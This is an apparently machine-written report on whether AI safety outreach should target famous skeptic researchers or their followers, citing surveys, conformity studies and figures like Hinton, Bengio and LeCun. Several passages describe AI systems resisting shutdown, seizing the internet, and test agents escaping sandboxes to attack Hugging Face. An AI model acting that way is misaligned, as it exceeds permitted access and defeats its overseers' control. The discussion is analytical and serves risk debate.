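# Whether AI safety outreach should target entrenched skeptics or the researchers who follow them

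## The question and the people it concerns

AI safety outreach informs people about the dangers of advanced AI and seeks their help in reducing them. Much of it concerns existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Machine learning researchers are an important audience because they build the systems and because journalists and legislators turn to them for advice. Some of the most famous researchers have publicly refused for years to accept that the risk deserves attention now.

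Someone doing AI safety outreach can argue with one of these famous skeptics, in private letters or on a stage. They can also talk to the researchers around the skeptic, most of whom have never taken a public position, or to the people who watch and read such arguments without joining in. Time for outreach is limited, so it matters which of these approaches changes anything.

### Terms

In this report, a "skeptic" is a researcher who publicly holds that existential risk from AI is negligible or not worth present concern. An "entrenched skeptic" is a famous skeptic who has defended that position in public for years and could not reverse it without visible embarrassment. Suppose a professor well known for her work on computer vision has said for eight years, in interviews and newspaper columns, that talk of AI killing everyone is fantasy. If she reversed her position, colleagues would quote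 her old columns back at her. Her view is also a "public commitment", a position stated openly under her own name, and people tend to defend such positions more than private ones.

The skeptic has six doctoral students. Two agree with her, one does not, and the other three have hardly thought about the matter and assume that she has. Whether or not they agree with her, all six are her followers, and so are her collaborators, her colleagues and any researchers elsewhere who take cues from her about which questions are serious.

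At a conference, she sits on a panel with a safety researcher in front of four hundred people. The audience and anyone who later watches the recording are onlookers, meaning people who watch or read an exchange without taking part, whether or not they are researchers. Her students in the audience are both followers and onlookers.

The safety researcher on that panel may be attempting persuasion, which means changing the mind of the person one is arguing with, or demonstration, which means arguing with one person to inform or sway those who are watching. The researcher could use the same words for either purpose, but the measure of success is different. Persuasion works if the professor later changes her mind, even if nobody in the hall notices. If she leaves more certain than she came, but three of her students start reading about the subject, the persuasion has failed and the demonstration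 has worked. The tactics can also conflict, because a remark that embarrasses her may please the audience but make her more entrenched.

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker answered that in-person debates seemed confrontational and poor at finding the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agreed and added that he had not proposed the debate to seek truth. He joked that the law forbade a duel and admitted that he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage. Then he answered Pinker's arguments in writing. The tone is comic, but the proposed debate was not meant to change Pinker's mind.

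### Why researchers disagree

The worry starts with how a capable AI system pursues a goal. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported a simple example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. If people told an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A much smarter one would understand that people wanted the reduction for their own benefit. Hinton takes limited comfort from this because he thinks present systems care about achieving whatever goal they are given, not about human well-being, and because a system may work out subgoals of its own, such as survival or control, that serve almost any task. Safety researchers call this last idea instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched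 on.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a possible scenario in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. AI systems do something harmful, such as shutting down air traffic control for weeks, and people try to take them offline. The systems respond by taking over the internet, so stopping them would wreck supply chains and perhaps kill millions of people.

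Skeptics dispute several of these steps. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* records a 2023 conversation between Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known skeptics, about an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. LeCun argued that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that engineers can leave this motive out of AI systems. He found it very unlikely that people capable of building a superintelligent system would fail to give it good objectives. He also thought the discussion premature, comparing it to designing seatbelts for a car that does not exist. Ng added that governments can order companies to shut down their servers but cannot switch off an escaped virus.

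Other objections are about knowledge and priorities. Alexander quotes Pinker denying that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, the computing professor Hussein Abbass calls percentage estimates of doom "absolutely unscientific". Unnamed critics in the same article complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from job losses and discrimination. Ball says in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity.

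Much of the disagreement is over whether future AI will resemble a tool or an agent. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and found that their beliefs formed two clusters, one around each view. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the survey predates the events of 2026, so the clusters are more informative than the exact percentages.

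### Where the main figures stand in late 2026

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. They no longer agree about where it leads. Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize, spoke at a closed briefing for US senators in September 2026 and wants government to require independent testing of models. Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, wants international controls comparable to those on nuclear arms. CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, calls him the most cited scientist alive. Both men became alarmed around 2023, when language models had advanced faster than they expected. Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist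 at Meta and now at his own company, AMI Labs, is the only one of the three without deep concern.

Ng founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and co-founded the online course provider Coursera. Constantin (2026) noted in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. His position had not softened by October 2026, when he attributed the warnings to companies that want publicity, investment and rules that would hamper free rival models, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He did accept that "important engineering work" remains, and compared it with the long process of making aircraft safe.

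Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, has studied AI and human cognition for four decades. She and LeCun argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark in the 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) interviewed her this March about enthusiasm for AI, a test of machine reasoning and AI agents. He does not list extinction among the topics, so the evidence for counting her as a skeptic comes mainly from the debate. LeCun and Ng are more clearly entrenched skeptics than she is.

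Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and co-wrote a textbook. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that more than 1,500 universities use it. He thinks a slowdown alone is too weak and wants developers to prove certain safety properties before they may release a system. He said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* in late November that people could lose control suddenly, or gradually by handing more and more of their work to machines.

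Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that Ng and LeCun discussed. In October 2025 the institute organised a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it.

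### What outreach can aim at

Advice about whom to approach often omits the goal of approaching them. The most modest goal is to persuade someone who thinks the risk is negligible that it is serious, or at least an open question. This is probably easiest with people who have published no opinion, including many of a skeptic's followers, but changing their minds reduces the risk only if it leads to action.

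Researchers can move into safety only if they are free to change their work. That favours doctoral students and recent graduates, who are still choosing topics, over senior professors with grants to honour and laboratories to run. Bengio is a major exception. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, as The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reported. Six doctoral students could hardly have raised that much, so for this aim one famous convert could outweigh a great many followers, though no one seems to know how to win one over.

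The value of a public endorsement depends even more on who gives it. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the leading US laboratories, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun's signature would have made headlines, while one more student's would have added little. But signing would have been a public reversal, which entrenched skeptics have the most reason to avoid. Famous researchers who have never taken a side may be better prospects, and framing the choice as skeptics against followers tends to leave them out. A large number of signatories can also partly substitute for famous names. In July 2026 more than 1,000 tech employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown.

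If the aim is support for regulation, onlookers are the natural target, because legislators and voters make the final decision. Researchers matter here as witnesses. Hinton said afterwards that the senators had responded well to a comparison with the testing of medicines; Ng had given the earlier Senate forum the opposite advice on extinction. A person can also support regulation without changing their mind about the risk. In the 2023 conversation, LeCun rejected any regulation of research but accepted it for products that endanger public safety, and Abbass, who dismisses the percentages, still urges governments to act. Someone who wants compulsory testing might persuade such people more easily by not mentioning extinction.

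Field's numbers suggest that this mixture of views is common. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. A researcher who holds both views might well join a safety project but decline to sign a statement about extinction.

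### Firmness and bias

None of this shows that the skeptics are wrong. The invented professor may have held her position for eight years because she read the arguments, found a gap in them and hasn't seen anyone close it. Yudkowsky holds the opposite view at least as firmly, and people who share his fears seldom count that against him. An outreach worker who treats a skeptic's firmness as a sign of bias is assuming that the skeptic is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

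Ignorance is a more specific charge, and Field's survey gives it some support. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and 63% of the whole sample had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. But skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the premise implausible have little reason to learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less about standard machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could accuse them of ignorance too. The charge also fits the famous skeptics badly. LeCun, for example, had co-written an article against the idea that AI would seek to dominate humanity about four years before his conversation with Ng.

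Both sides also attribute each other's views to motives. Ng points to business interests. Russell replies that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was warning of extinction in 2015, before the company existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology shares whose price a warning could raise, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. When someone in the 2023 audience asked how to interpret the split between Bengio and LeCun over the pause, LeCun spoke of an old friendship and of Bengio's political opinions, which gave onlookers little help in judging who was right about the danger.

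It is more useful to ask what a skeptic has ruled out and whether it has happened. In 2023 Ng called an AI escape implausible for decades or longer. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Ng described the episode as a set of engineering problems. The attack does not refute his 2023 claim, though his response to it can look like a refusal to learn from events. His claim was about a system clever enough to outwit billions of people who did not want it to harm them, and agents that get out of a badly built test environment fall well short of that. The attack is still evidence about how present systems pursue goals, and Ng should account for it.

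## What it takes for a famous researcher to reverse a public position

An entrenched skeptic who publicly reverses her position faces embarrassment, and she may have an employer, investors or a line of research that depends on her old view. These pressures are real, but they explain less of famous skeptics' resistance than people doing outreach often assume. Hinton and Bengio, who did change their views, had little on record to take back. A group of skeptics who faced almost none of these pressures barely changed their views in eight weeks of argument.

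### Public commitment

The classic evidence on commitment comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They gave 101 New York University students the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each student also saw or heard the answers of three supposed fellow participants, which were unanimous and plainly wrong on two thirds of the trials. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, and the others' answers appeared as lights on a panel that an accomplice controlled.

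Some students only gave their answers, while others wrote down their own judgment before they saw the group's. The experimenters varied how permanent that written record was. Over two series of trials, the group gave 24 wrong answers that a student could copy.

| What the student did before seeing the group's answers | Students | Mean number of errors that followed the group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 13 | 5.92 |
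| Wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial | 11 | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 11 | 1.37 |
| Signed the sheet and handed it in | 13 | 1.38 |

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who made a lasting record of their answers conformed about three quarters less. Signing the record made no further difference. In a face-to-face version, students who signed made slightly more errors than those who did not (2.52 against 1.67), but the gap could be chance. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets felt that others could still read them, but they did not test this. The results are therefore better evidence that a lasting record holds people to a position than that publicity does, though a famous skeptic's position is both recorded and public.

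The experiment is an imperfect model of a dispute about AI, because nobody offered the students an argument or a new measurement. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished normative influence, which is pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which is accepting what others say as evidence about the world. Their commitment results mainly concern the first. They give a reason to expect that an open letter with a thousand signatures will not change the mind of an entrenched skeptic, but they are much weaker evidence of how he would respond to a discovery. The students had also written down the right answer while the group was wrong, so commitment protected them from a mistake. If LeCun is right about AI, his long public record is protecting him in the same way.

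### Reputation, employers and research programmes

Admitting an error is unpleasant for anyone whose standing rests on good judgment. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio called it difficult to accept having been wrong, "for ourselves and in the eyes of others". LeCun's history may make him less sensitive than most to disapproval. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he argued for neural networks in the 1980s, and other researchers mocked the idea for decades before it became the basis of modern AI. After that experience, he may see little reason to treat isolation as a sign of error. But he has also made changing his position harder by insulting the people he would have to join.

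Employers may also make it harder for a researcher to reverse a public position. Deutsch and Gerard found some evidence that shared stakes increase conformity. They told some students that the five most accurate groups out of twenty would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded correct answers, the errors that followed the group rose from 5.92 to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students said without prompting that they felt obligated to the others. A salary and years of shared work presumably create a stronger sense of obligation.

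Hinton worked at Google for more than a decade. He told the company in March 2023 that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, wrote that he left so that he could speak freely. Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, gave his age, 75, as another reason. Hinton had therefore changed his mind while he still worked at Google, and his job affected how openly he could say so.

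LeCun is the opposite case, because he left his employer and kept his opinion. De Agostini (2026) recounts in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, seven of them as chief AI scientist. Critics used to attribute his views to Meta's commercial interests, and that explanation looks weaker now. But he has a new commercial interest in AMI Labs, which builds world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action, and LeCun expects such systems to overtake the language models that other companies sell.

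This ties his view of the danger to his research. If language models led straight to human-level AI, he would have been wrong about how soon the danger could arrive and about the technology he built his company on. But he could still believe in world models and come to fear them, since he says they would be more capable than the language models he considers too weak to threaten anyone.

### What moved Hinton and Bengio

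In a spring 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton said, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He has explained the switch in several ways. He told Lazarus, in an interview for *The Spectator*, that a Google language model had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that he cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and how far such systems had come in five years.

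Another explanation came from his own work. In remarks collected on a web page of notes, *Geoffrey Hinton*, he recalled trying to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power. The attempt made him appreciate that thousands of digital machines can run the same network with identical weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Bengio's essay explains that computers can therefore pass knowledge to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. All of these explanations concern what machines can do, and none is an argument that a safety advocate put to him.

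Hinton had made some awkward remarks before he changed his position. According to the London Review of Books, he once answered a question about the social consequences of his work by saying that he would have done it anyway, because discovery was too sweet. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes an interview from before his resignation in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios and praised Google's caution. But he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of extinction. Ignoring a threat commits a researcher far less than campaigning against the people who warn of it.

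Bengio's account is more detailed and separates the effect of arguments from the effect of events. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which explains how a machine smarter than people could escape their control. He understood the argument and accepted that the question deserved attention, but he did not change his work because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were incompetent, and he expected large benefits long before any danger.

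When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its errors. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 with visible progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had written papers about and had thought language models lacked. As far as he could tell, its designers had mostly added computing power and data without changing anything fundamental. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the letter calling for a pause. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

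Bengio's own research might have made him resist changing his position, but it also gave him a reason to change it. He had spent over two years on a method for closing the reasoning gap, and once he saw how small the gap had become, he thought his project might help close it. LeCun also thinks that language models lack essential abilities and works on supplying them, yet he remains a skeptic, so a stake in a line of research does not determine whether a researcher will change position.

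Bengio also had personal concerns. He wrote that his 20-month-old grandchild was constantly in his thoughts, and that the new view was painful to accept because he had built his career around doing good. TIME reported that adjusting took him all winter and much of spring. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he was sorting through the arguments partly because he "would really like to be convinced" that there was no need to worry. He has not returned to his earlier position. In October 2025, he was warning that competition between companies could produce machines with "preservation goals" of their own, according to Fortune (2025).

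Bengio acted on the argument about four years after reading it, but only about half a year after ChatGPT's release. The book probably helped by giving him a way to interpret what he saw in 2023, but it did not move him to act by itself.

Bengio had not been an entrenched skeptic either. He had helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and he led a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership from 2020 to 2022. He had already expressed concern about the technology in public, so his warning about extinction extended his position more than it contradicted it. He did have to give up the belief that his own work was beneficial.

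Both accounts are self-reports, and people are often wrong about why they changed their minds. Two cases are also a very small sample. A skeptic who changes her mind quietly doesn't give interviews about it, so the famous reversals may not be typical.

### LeCun from 2019 to 2026

LeCun has a public record of skepticism about AI risk that Hinton and Bengio lacked. In 2019 he co-wrote an article against the idea that AI would seek to dominate people. Fortune (2023) was already presenting him in June of that year as the dissenter among the three Turing Award winners. He has since repeated his position in interviews and on social media, for mostly the same reasons.

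LeCun's first reason is that intelligent beings understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, while language models, in his view, do these things primitively or not at all. He made this argument in an early 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted at length in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, and supported it with an estimate. The text that trains a large model comes to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much.

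The blogger who compiled the excerpts checked these figures and found a source that puts the nerve's capacity at about a tenth of LeCun's number, which would leave the child ahead by a factor of about five. They added that the amount of useful information in that stream is probably far smaller than the raw count.

LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer would stay correct about 37% of the time. LeCun called independence a very strong assumption, and it fails for a model that corrects its own mistakes.

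Fridman objected that the same reasoning, a few years earlier, would not have predicted how well language models work. LeCun replied that their success was a triumph for self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by filling in missing parts of its data. He had advocated this approach for years, but he conceded that the gains from making the models bigger had surprised him. So the systems that upset Bengio's expectations were fairly consistent with LeCun's. He thinks their fluency fools people into assuming they also have the rest of human intelligence.

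LeCun seems to have given some ground on what AI systems can do since he told Fridman that language models "can't really reason". By May 2026 he was telling Axios that they were "still not very good at reasoning", as quoted in Capacity. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His assessment of the danger did not change. He told the same audience that an AI takeover was science fiction and that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity.

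He argued in Seoul that AI improves step by step in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot appear suddenly and take charge. He said developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, and he considers building AI safer than building jets, given proper standards. This engineering view is coherent, but it depends on dangerous faults appearing early, while they are still small enough to repair. Bengio disagrees, because he thinks highly autonomous systems could escape control within a few years, before anyone has learned how to make them controllable.

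In an interview that Forlini published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about human extinction. The phrase "zero concerns" refers in the article to recent incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, including the July attack on Hugging Face, although the headline applies it to extinction. LeCun blamed the people who ran the tests. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes meant to isolate them from the outside world were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents entirely preventable and said that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

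Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness that week as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm, so part of this is common ground. But LeCun's description of the agents does not resolve the worry. A person with the same assignment would normally understand that breaking into another company's computers was not allowed. When agents carry out an assignment in ways that the people who gave it would never have accepted, that is misalignment, a gap between what people intend and what an AI system does. Better sandboxes would have prevented this attack, but they would not have changed what the agents would do given the opportunity. LeCun would find it harder to explain an escape from a well-built sandbox this way.

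He also objects to the people who warn about AI risk. He told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has given much attention to AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic" and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". He thinks the warnings themselves do harm. In May he told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. De Agostini reports that he fears extinction less than regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

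A safety advocate with ties to effective altruism would therefore have very little credibility with him. Hinton and Bengio would have far more, as old colleagues who shared the Turing Award with him. We don't know what they have said to him in private, but he has kept his public position through more than three years of their warnings.

### Whether more effort would change a skeptic's mind

After one of LeCun's exchanges on Twitter, a commenter guessed that he was hardly trying. LeCun had accused his opponents of frightening teenagers, which the commenter took as a sign that he thought they ranked below him and that almost any reply would do. The commenter expected that if a ban on training larger models gained political support, LeCun would take his opponents more seriously, think harder and probably come to see the danger. The commenter concluded that safety advocates should contradict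 him openly and not worry about alienating him. Another commenter disagreed, citing research on motivated reasoning, and said that a skeptic who put in more effort would only find cleverer ways to keep his view.

Events have tested the first prediction a little. By October 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both talking about slowing development, and they carried much more political weight than LeCun's opponents on Twitter. He called one of them deluded in response, and he was still talking about teenagers. This is only slight evidence against the hopeful commenter's view, because a call for a slower pace is milder than a training ban and no outsider knows how much thought LeCun has given the matter. Both commenters also assumed that he is wrong.

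There is better evidence on how much effort it takes to change someone's mind from people who are not famous. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven skeptics who took part were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them.

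The project lasted eight weeks. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each estimate changed by about a fifth, and the concerned one was still more than 160 times the skeptical one. Many participants said their estimates had moved for reasons other than the arguments.

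Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain this. The groups also largely agreed that very capable AI is coming. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed over what happens next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance of AI doing humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

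The skeptics mostly expected the world to keep changing slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. They said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. One of the strongest test questions was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants' own forecasts implied that even this would close only about 5% of the gap on average. This fits the pessimistic commenter's prediction that effort would not bring agreement. His explanation fits less well, because people who are only getting better at defending their views do not usually specify in advance what would change their minds.

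In the discussion under the institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history, while skeptics can point to the historical record. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if this one could not persuade careful forecasters who had little to lose by changing their minds, that was strong evidence of its weakness. His point deserves weight, but superforecasters earned their reputations largely on questions that resolve within a few years, and the institute leaves open whether that accuracy extends to forecasts about 2100.

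That reader's remark also bears on what a researcher stands to lose by reversing a position. Most of these skeptics were not famous machine learning researchers. They had no decade of public statements to disown, and no laboratory or company that depended on language models being harmless. They still hardly changed their views, so an entrenched skeptic might well keep his position even if he had nothing to lose by changing it. The comparison is limited, because Hinton and Bengio used technical knowledge that most superforecasters lack to recognise how unexpected the new models were, and specialists may respond to evidence that generalists cannot judge.

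Longer engagement did no better in an earlier tournament that the institute's researchers ran on a range of threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Academic disputes are a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with an opponent, and about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. But the scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, and all of them had volunteered to work with an adversary. LeCun has given no sign of wanting to do that with people he considers paranoid.

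A long private correspondence with a famous skeptic might therefore establish which observation would change his mind and get him to say so beforehand, but it probably won't persuade him while it is going on. Bengio's experience suggests that an argument can have little effect until a new system makes it vivid. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative question for both groups.

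## How far other researchers follow a famous one

A famous convert can bring money and publicity, and people who court an entrenched skeptic usually also expect other researchers to follow him, from his students and colleagues to strangers who trust his judgment. On the same assumption, his continued skepticism holds them all back. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for existential risk from AI. Indirect evidence suggests that most researchers do not take their estimates of the danger from any one famous person, though such a person may have more influence over what they work on and what they will say in public.

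### Opinion leaders and easily influenced people

The assumption resembles an old theory in sociology. In the 1940s and 1950s, Paul Lazarsfeld, Elihu Katz and their colleagues proposed a "two-step flow" to explain how the mass media shape opinion when people also listen to each other. In this theory, news first reaches a small number of "opinion leaders", who then pass it on to the people around them. *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery* (Centola, 2020) describes these leaders as the main receivers of media messages and the main route by which the messages spread. If machine learning works like this, a conversation with one opinion leader could reach a whole department.

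The theory does not explain how influence over a few neighbours becomes a change across a whole population. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tried to explain this with computer simulations. Each simulated person starts with option A and has a threshold, which is a fraction of the people they listen to. They switch to option B once at least that fraction have switched.

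Each person also influences some number of others, picked at random. Watts and Dodds called the 10% who influence the most people "influentials". They switched one person to B, counted everyone who then followed, directly or through others, and repeated this many times with new networks. They then compared the average count when they started with an influential to the average when they started with an ordinary person.

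Under the threshold rule, the outcome depends heavily on the audience. Suppose a doctoral student will take AI risk seriously once a fifth of the people she listens to do. One convert is enough if she listens to five people, but it takes four if she listens to twenty. Watts and Dodds call people who switch after a single example early adopters. An idea spreads through the whole network only if enough early adopters are connected to each other. When they are, an ordinary person can often start the spread just as well as an influential one. When too few are connected, even an influential person's effect usually dies out within a step or two.

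Under most of the conditions Watts and Dodds tried, influentials were only modestly more important than average people. In one limited range of network densities, they mattered more, and the extra spread they caused was more than proportional to their extra contacts. But easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people drove most of the large changes.

The hypothetical professor in the first section has three students who have hardly thought about AI risk. In the simulation, converting her would win them over if their thresholds were low enough, but so would converting one of their fellow students, because each person gives equal weight to everyone they listen to. Prestige in the simulation only means having more listeners. Real doctoral students presumably give more weight to their supervisor than to a fellow student, so the simulation probably understates the professor's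 influence over her own group.

Watts and Dodds's model also leaves out most of what makes a skeptic famous. They follow Katz and Lazarsfeld in defining opinion leaders by their direct personal influence, which excludes newspaper columnists and media personalities. They treat the influence of someone like Oprah Winfrey as a separate question. LeCun is an opinion leader in this sense to the people who work with him, but most machine learning researchers know him from talks, interviews and social media. In the basic version of the model, influentials also rarely have many times more contacts than average, while LeCun's audience is very large. Nobody in the simulation looks at evidence, and Watts and Dodds call their models neither realistic nor exhaustive. Their work is a good reason to ask how receptive the audience is before asking how famous the speaker is, but we can't use it to estimate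 how many researchers would follow a particular person.

### Surveys before and after 2023

Hinton and Bengio changed their public positions in spring 2023, mainly because new language models had surprised them, while LeCun and Ng kept theirs. This allows a rough test. If researchers follow famous colleagues, surveys of the field should show a change soon afterwards.

The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has run four rounds since 2016, all with people who had published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Views on AI Existential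 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main extinction question from 2023 with its answers.

| Survey round | Respondents | Chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run impact question: median 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Long-run impact question: 48% of respondents gave at least 10% | 2059 |
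| October 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction question: median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction question: median 10%, mean 18.3% | 2042 |

Respondents to the long-run impact question divided 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. Respondents to the extinction question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other versions of the extinction question specified a cause or a time limit.

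Whether concern appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the survey question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which question they answered. The 2022 figure was 48%, so concern appears to have fallen by ten points in the year of the reversals if we use the lower 2023 figure, and to have risen by three if we use the higher one.

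In 2016 the median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. So about half a year after Hinton and Bengio had spoken up, the median estimate was roughly the same as in 2016.

By December 2024, the median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. But the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small number of them move from 5% to 10%.

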